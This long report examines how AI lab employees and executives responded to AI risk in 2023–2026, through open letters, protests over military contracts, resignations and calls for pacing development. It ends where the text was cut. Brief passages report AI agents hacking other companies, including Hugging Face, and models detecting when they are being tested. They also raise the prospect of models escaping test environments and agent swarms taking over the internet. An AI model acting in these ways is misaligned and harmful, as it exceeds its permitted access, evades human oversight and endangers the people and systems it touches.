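The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published the first of these letters in March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

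All three did sign a statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published that May. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Many of their employees signed too, at little risk to themselves, since their leaders had signed and the statement did not require anyone to change what they were doing. Nobody seems to have published how many lab employees signed either letter.

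In June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They didn't ask anyone to slow down. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. Only five still worked at a frontier lab. Four of those, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed openly.

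In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, but SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, from Stephen's Lighthouse, named Leo Gao of OpenAI as a signatory and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had not signed. Other lab staff may be among the 50,000, but if many had signed, the organisers would have had good reason to advertise it.

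### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees published a statement about pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development across companies or countries. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

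*Pacing the Frontier* says that the labs believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories say nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They add that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing all frontier development together.

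On this basis, the signatories make a single request, that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace automated AI development at the frontier. They don't ask any company to slow down now, and they leave open who would decide to use the tools and on what evidence. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed while calling pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be needed. She signed because, in her view, nobody can safely invent such a measure in the middle of a crisis.

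The signatories were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to run his own lab, had also signed by July 30, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

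Many of the less famous signatories build models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. At least five of the OpenAI signatories have job titles that mention pre-training. Concern about speed therefore extends beyond the labs' safety teams, although the list can't show how common it is among capability researchers.

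OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. On the same day, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Signing probably took more courage at Google or Meta than at Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed.

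The companies gave up little by making these endorsements. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison notes that OpenAI also signed another letter that week, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). A company can consistently support both positions, but pacing AI development gets harder once developers anywhere can download and improve a strong model. OpenAI did not have to say which aim it would give up if the two conflicted.

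### How many signed, and what the rates mean

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,134 on the first evening. The total rose to 1,293 by the morning of July 30, and Willison gives 1,324 on August 2. On the first evening, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from three companies with the size of their staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

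| Company | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also count mentions in the published comments. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the same day has slightly lower counts of 533 for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google. The difference hardly matters, since Anthropic's share would be 9.6% with the lower figure.

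The staff numbers are a bigger problem. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, and they cover everyone from researchers to sales staff. As an illustration with invented proportions, suppose that half of Anthropic's 5,567 people do technical work and that 85% of its signatures came from them. Then 464 of about 2,784 technical staff would have signed, or 17%, compared with 9.8% of all staff. Removing non-researchers from the staff total alone would overstate the share of researchers who signed, because some non-researchers signed too, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

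The 1.9% figure for Google may also overstate the share of DeepMind staff who signed. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the headcount of 10,219 presumably covers only DeepMind. But the signatures include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief in its cloud business who works with media companies.

Even perfectly accurate signing rates wouldn't establish a minimum or maximum for how many employees are worried. Some who signed were barely worried. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Other employees may have been worried but not signed because they didn't see the statement in time, feared for their careers, distrusted the US government or found the text too weak.

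Uneven circulation explains part of the low turnout, but perhaps not most of it. Organisers had collected over 1,100 signatures by the time they published the statement, and Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on senior people. After July 28, though, few lab employees can have missed it. The list was still open, but it grew by only 190 names (17%) in the next five days, and just 31 of those came after the morning of July 30. Most of the people who hadn't signed by August had probably heard of the statement, whatever their reasons for not signing.

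A petition inside a lab can win almost universal support. In November 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman. That letter concerned their own company and livelihoods, and it reached nearly everyone, so comparing it with the 3.3% doesn't show how little employees care about AI risk.

Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. Its staff may be more worried, which would fit the company's reputation, or they may have felt safer signing alongside their chief executive. Employer approval can't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI endorsed the statement too. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. Its employees may be less worried, or the organisers may have had no contacts there.

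### Wording that many could accept

Mowshowitz attributes the high number of signatures to three drafting choices. The organisers asked for preparation and postponed the decision on whether to slow down. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause" or "shutdown". They also avoided spelling out the threat to human survival. An employee could therefore sign without believing in a high risk of extinction or wanting any change this year. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

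Only two known lab employees signed the October 2025 call for a halt, while 1,324 signed the weaker *Pacing the Frontier* the following summer. The letters differed in more than wording. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the October call, had long criticised the labs, and a week before *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) calls that incident almost certainly the main catalyst for the later letter. Still, the lack of lab signatures on the October call is a reason not to count the 1,324 as supporters of a halt.

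Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, thought the organisers had conceded too much. He called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 and praised its clear warning about automated research, but objected to other parts. He responded to its opening hope of "a dramatically better future" by saying that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also suspected that "emerging risks" would make the public think of models escaping from test environments, while many signatories had extinction in mind. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

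Mowshowitz preferred that sentence, but argued that the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. That seems likely, and it supports much of Soares's case. If one word would have put them off, their support for restraint is weak, or at least they don't want to express it where their employers can see.

### Objections from the other side

A more common complaint was that the signatories could stop the work themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking the government to halt what they were doing. The AI Daily Brief reported that others, including one critic inside Google DeepMind, accused them of showing off their virtue. It concluded that co-founders and a chief executive had enough standing to propose a date, draft criteria or assemble a coalition, but had done none of these.

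Vie McCoy of OpenAI answered that the signatories wanted the government to do something the labs cannot do on their own. A lab might believe this, according to Lawfare, because each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. McCoy's answer works for a slowdown across all the frontier labs, but less well for the preparations, which the labs could begin without the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made this point in his own comment when he asked the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Competition law may limit how far the labs can cooperate, a concern Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed.

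Other critics saw self-interest, since incumbents could use a pacing regime to protect their lead from newcomers, and many signatories presumably own shares in those incumbents. The policy analyst Adam Thierer found it outrageous that the two leading American labs wanted constraints on the entire sector, and predicted that a global body would not restrain China. The suspicion of self-interest fits the companies' endorsements better than the individual signatures, because staff at Meta and Thinking Machines also signed, and a slowdown that froze the current ranking would hurt companies trying to catch up. Mixed motives are still hard to rule out, since a signatory at Anthropic could be both frightened and well placed to profit.

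Some opponents warned of international tyranny, arguing that whoever controls the pace of AI would hold enormous power. Daniel Faggella, who supports the statement, replied that releasing uncontrollable AI in every direction would be terrible too, and that pacing was an attempt at something in between. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who took the worry more seriously, wrote that many slowdown proposals put control of AI into a few hands. He signed because he expected a mechanism invented during a crisis to be even worse. The statement doesn't describe any mechanism, so neither side can use it to show that the eventual one would be safe or tyrannical.

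Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the letter would have any effect. One argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government with little wish to share control of an important technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they lack expertise and want political cover for acting.

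### Supporting a slowdown and stopping work

The clearest evidence of what signatories would accept comes from the comments some of them published. Gao, who had also signed the call for a prohibition, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that everyone had to slow down together. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. All three make restraint conditional on what others do, and Moore comes close to rejecting unilateral restraint outright. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, so the rest may think differently.

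A signature is weaker than a promise to stop work if others do. Hadfield and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed the same text for different reasons. Hadfield wanted only the option of slowing down, while Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future. Neither promised to stop work, even if every rival did.

Still, the signatories asked a government to help build something that could hold back their own employers and reduce the value of their shares. That is reasonable evidence that at least several hundred named lab employees would tolerate a slowdown that applied to everyone. It is very little evidence about unilateral restraint, because people who would stop alone and people who never would had equally good reasons to sign. Signatories could even cite the statement's point about competitive pressure as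 a respectable reason to carry on.

Strong language is also a poor guide to what signers will do. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell described the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" while working as an operations manager at Anthropic, one of the companies attempting it. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger also signed as Anthropic employees. Coxon resigned about six weeks later. Hubinger publicly backed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune (2026), but stayed at the company.

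## Refusals, resignations and threats to leave

Far fewer lab employees resign or refuse a task than sign letters. The best comparison is at Google, where staff fought management over military AI in 2018 and again in 2026. Both disputes were about how a customer would use AI rather than whether to build it, but they show how far employees will go to oppose a company that wants to proceed, and how much the company will concede.

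### Two disputes at Google

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against it and that about a dozen were resigning, some over ethics and some over a lack of openness. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the final count at roughly 4,000 signatures. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the Pentagon from getting its system, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

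The second dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse the same demands. The letter's organizers worked for neither company. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories withheld their names. By March 10 the total was nearly 900.

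OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. After protests by staff and a boycott by some customers, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff may have helped bring that about, but nobody can separate their influence from the customers'.

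More than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in late April, urging him to reject classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the letter openly. Google signed the contract anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures at Google | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 600 before the deal, about 1,000 a week later |
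| Known resignations | About 12 | At least 4 by late October |
| Google's decision | Did not renew the contract | Signed the contract and defended it |

In both disputes, three or four people are known to have resigned for every 1,000 who signed. The numbers are tiny and the 2026 count is a minimum, but they don't suggest that the 2018 protesters were much more willing to quit. The later protest had fewer signatures, and Google had less reason to give in.

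Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why their influence had shrunk. They blamed cost-cutting, layoffs and executives' hopes that AI could replace engineers. Organising had also become harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 management never clearly told staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal and some didn't know about the letter against it.

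Google had more to lose by backing down in 2026 than in 2018, so the staff's weaker position may not be the whole explanation, and a protest as large as the one in 2018 might also have failed. Google had described Maven as a test limited to unclassified images. When Anthropic rejected the new terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the government named eight companies in its May 1 agreements.

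Some DeepMind staff in London then sought a formal, individual right to decline projects on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this was one of their demands when they asked Google in May 2026 to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as the Gemini assistant. According to the union, 98% of its members at DeepMind supported the bid, but the rest of the staff had not voted. A right to refuse would make restraint much easier for individuals, who could turn down a project and keep their jobs. It would restrain the company only if so many people used it that managers could not reassign the work.

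### A threat from one important person

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal and thought mass action would fail. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that Google would not have cared if 100 ordinary research engineers had quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. Ten such people, or even one, might be enough.

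Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues asking Dean to act, and found several senior employees who signalled that they would back him. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, so Dean would have something specific to demand if Pichai asked what would make him stay. The two men had lunch in March, and Google signed in April without binding limits on weapons or surveillance.

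In an article for Transformer, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat should have won at least some binding terms. That inference is weak, since Pichai could have refused. Dean did leave Google that summer, but he has not publicly linked his departure to the contract. The idea that one star researcher could stop a project therefore remains untested.

In March, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief and the memory of Maven had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google, in case it backed out again. A history of protest can therefore put off customers even when management ignores the protesters. Here it may have delayed the deal but did not prevent it.

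Turner resigned, and others followed over the next few months. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security and feared that the military would use Google's products against Europeans like himself, resigned. In October the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori had already stopped working for a time, starting the day after the deal became known, by combining sick leave with holiday. A count of resignations would not have included this private refusal.

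### Departures over the dangers of AI itself

OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, left in May and wrote that products had taken priority over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo also left that spring and refused the company's exit terms. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that humanity was in grave danger.

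Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is better evidence of restraint, because he worked on making models more capable and gave up a large benefit. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry.

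Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was also troubled that models could now detect when people were testing them. He was judging where the work was leading, and colleagues could reasonably disagree. Researchers have to make that kind of judgement more often about general AI than about a weapons contract.

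He also asked other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Nolan reported that two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed parts of his warning but stayed. Staying did not necessarily mean rejecting his appeal, since researchers can call for different conditions without resigning.

At least one more person publicly resigned over safety within a month. David Robinson left OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that releasing products and repairing faults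 afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's departure may be unrelated to Coxon's, and it did not directly remove anyone from building models, because he wrote safety reports. Kirsch's reasons overlapped with Coxon's, since he also doubted that Google's governance would let it develop superintelligence safely. No wave of resignations among the people who train models has become public.

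Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention, which grew when the chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown that same week. Coxon probably added pressure to an existing movement, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for a slower pace in an essay published before the resignation, and the petition by lab staff was already six weeks old. Whatever influence Coxon had came from publicity, so it did not depend on whether Anthropic could fill his job.

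### How many people leave

*Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) counts Coxon and nine other researchers who had resigned and issued warnings by September 19, 2026. Some feared future systems, others objected to how people use current ones, and still others wanted more freedom to speak.

The LinkedIn headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add up to 26,259 people. Ten people would be about 0.04% of that total. Many employees don't build models, so the share among researchers must be higher, but the ten resigned over several years, so the share in any one year is lower. Even if journalists had missed four out of five such resignations, the total would be only 50, or 0.2%.

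The gap between what researchers say they would do and what they do looks just as wide within DeepMind. In a 2019 survey, 31% of machine-learning researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their employer began work on autonomous weapons. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that the 200 staff who signed a 2024 letter against military contracts were about 5% of the workforce, implying a total of about 4,000. Three DeepMind researchers, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori, are known to have resigned over the 2026 contract, which is less than 0.1% of 4,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the survey respondents, because they imagined a project to build weapons, whereas Google sold a general model under terms that did not rule out weapons.

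Counting public resignations also misses most of the ways people can withhold their work. If 10% of the three companies' staff left each year, and one in 20 of those left mainly because the work seemed dangerous (both figures are invented), about 130 people a year would be leaving over safety, far more than the ten who made the news. Most would probably give a polite reason or none. Even a famous person's exit can be hard to classify, as Dean's was.

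Some people who think frontier AI is too dangerous never apply to the labs. A talented student may choose medicine or an academic career instead, and no lab will record a refusal. This group could outnumber those who resign. But the public does not see these decisions, they put no pressure on management, and the labs have hired thousands of other people.

### When nearly everyone threatened to leave

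OpenAI has already had to respond to a threat by its employees to leave. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, about nine in ten employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the board left.

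The revolt shows that lab staff can organise a mass threat to leave within days, and that such a threat can work. A lab that lost all its researchers would still have its computers and models, but few people who knew how to improve them. If 90% of the staff at a frontier lab threatened to leave over a training run, its leaders would find it very hard to go ahead.

A revolt over safety would lack some of the advantages employees had in 2023. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and they would have gone on doing much the same work. Staff who think the work itself is dangerous can't make that kind of threat, because continuing it at a rival would defeat their purpose. They would have to give up the work, at least for a while.

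Employees also had a financial reason to join the revolt, because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A safety pause would probably lower the value of their shares. Signing the 2023 letter also carried little risk of punishment because senior managers signed it too, whereas staff who opposed a training run would be challenging the people who decide their pay.

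The demand in the 2023 letter was simple, and a handful of directors could meet it at once. It didn't require anyone to settle which systems are dangerous, what evidence would justify stopping, or when it would be safe to resume, or to wait for another company to act. Employees who want more safety disagree about those questions, and many also think that stopping alone would merely help a competitor.

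An event could still unite people. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 helped produce a petition with more than 1,300 signatures, though not a strike. Staff could agree in advance on a specific trigger for action, such as a lab restarting training without outside approval after a serious escape. Otherwise, they would probably spend the first days of a crisis arguing about what to demand.

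The revolt is also a reason not to assume that employee power always favours restraint. OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to its mission rather than to investors, and it was one of the few bodies with authority over the chief executive. The board's complaint was about his candour, not a dangerous model, and staff may have had good reasons to think it had acted badly. Still, their threat to leave led to the removal of most of the board members, who were supposed to be able to stop the company.

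### What keeps worried staff in place

Unvested shares give people a reason to postpone resigning, and there is usually another vesting date ahead. When Coxon left, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a great deal. Axios noted that researchers who had resigned over safety earlier, particularly at Google, had done so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Mayrhofer said that his position was privileged. As a tenured academic, he didn't depend on Google's salary, and he didn't blame team members who stayed.

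Immigration rules add to this pressure. An H-1B visa allows 60 days between jobs, and the employers best able to hire an AI researcher that quickly are other AI companies. A foreign researcher who thinks a lab is reckless may therefore find it easier to move to a competitor than to leave the field, and the move looks like ambition to outsiders.

Contracts can stop people who leave from explaining why. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises a BBC report in which Liguori said her terms in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, arguing that stating facts is not criticism. She also said people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Terms like these, or those OpenAI dropped in 2024, can lead more people to leave quietly than publicly.

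Whistleblower law does little for someone who refuses to build a model. Such laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and training a dangerous system may be legal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, extends protection to disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which may exclude many people who train models. It also doesn't protect refusal, so an employer might still be free to dismiss a researcher who turned down the work. The right that the DeepMind staff requested would protect researchers who refuse.

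AIWI has published 22 whistleblower cases from AI and technology companies, six named and 16 anonymous. Many of the whistleblowers later founded organisations or continued in the field, and one of the six named still works at Microsoft. All six named cases had some effect on the company, although AIWI counts public scrutiny alone as an effect. AIWI selected its cases from more than 70 that it could find, and complaints that management buried would be hard to find.

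Employees who talk to outsiders have reason to expect scrutiny. According to AIWI's summary of the anonymous cases, OpenAI built a tool that uses internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. In 2026, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company may legitimately protect secrets, and some leaks could be dangerous. But a worried colleague who doesn't know the facts may conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

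Many staff also believe they do more good by staying, a reason that is harder to dismiss than the material barriers to leaving. A safety researcher who resigns stops doing that work, and the replacement may care less about safety. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most influence over a lab's decisions are also among the most concerned, and losing them could make the lab more reckless.

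Turner replies that working from the inside is worth little if the people who do it never win anything. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had defended this approach, yet the Pentagon contract contained no binding concession to his staff's ethical concerns. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and that Google apparently withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Outsiders can't tell how much quiet influence insiders have, so the case for staying is almost impossible to check.

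Staying can also weaken a future threat to leave. Managers who have seen employees stay after one line is crossed will expect them to stay after the next. Someone who stays to keep their influence can partly avoid this by telling colleagues beforehand what would make them resign, as Dean and others came close to doing with the 2018 weapons pledge. Turner argues that signatories should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge, renounced it, or quit.

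## What lab leaders say about stopping, and what their companies have done

Employees can put pressure on a lab, but its leaders decide whether a training run goes ahead. During 2026, the heads of most leading American labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, though almost all of them want to slow down together. When their companies held back alone, they did so for days or weeks, usually after an accident.

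### What the leaders have said

| Leader | Date (2026) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | September 6 | Would hold back alone "as needed" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 12 | Would slow if others did; has since delayed one training run alone |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 12 | Would slow with others; willing to start safety work before any law |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | September 12 | Agrees that the industry should slow; no known promise to act alone |
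| Elon Musk, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | September 12 | Agrees that the industry should slow; no known promise to act alone |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 28 | Opposes slowing |

Amodei's position moved furthest. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, and that authoritarian countries would keep going if every company in a democracy stopped. By June his company thought that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). In September he published an essay calling for a slowdown. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in prevention was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up (Isaac, 2026,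 *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over the entire internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Most of Amodei's plan, as described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), depends on other labs and on governments. Frontier labs would give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. The labs and democratic governments would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then adding tests before release, and ending with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The only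 step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting the evaluators, a form of oversight that doesn't oblige it to slow down.

Amodei's speed limit responds to his own January argument about authoritarian countries. He now says that a country that went from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. That makes an agreement more attractive to both sides, but it doesn't make cheating easier to detect.

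Altman changed his mind more suddenly. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that ill-considered regulations must not slow America's AI efforts (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. He called the hack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". On July 29 he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he would support legislation to slow development. Axios described him as trying to take both sides, because OpenAI was also backing investment in openly available AI.

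Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than Altman's remarks by promising that OpenAI would hold back alone if necessary. In the same essay, *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He wants governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce these bars on every developer. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that greatly speeding up this research is not necessarily what researchers should collectively do.

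Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", and Hassabis also agreed that a slower pace was needed. Such agreement is easy to give, and Musk had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him.

The leaders also disagree about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three proposals from July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews before release. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Amodei's agency and Hassabis's body would both act only when a company wanted to release a model, so a lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

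Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that the United States should speed up and that the benefits of making AI widely available exceed the risks "by quite a margin" (Nolan, 2026, *As the AI industry calls for help to "pace" AI development*). In line with this view, Meta that same week raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 to about $130 billion. Not everyone senior at Meta agrees with him, since its chief scientist signed the July petition.

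No head of a Chinese lab took part in the September exchange. The clearest promise from a Chinese developer dates from May 2024, when Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", but Chinese labs have given little public evidence for or against that prediction.

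### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

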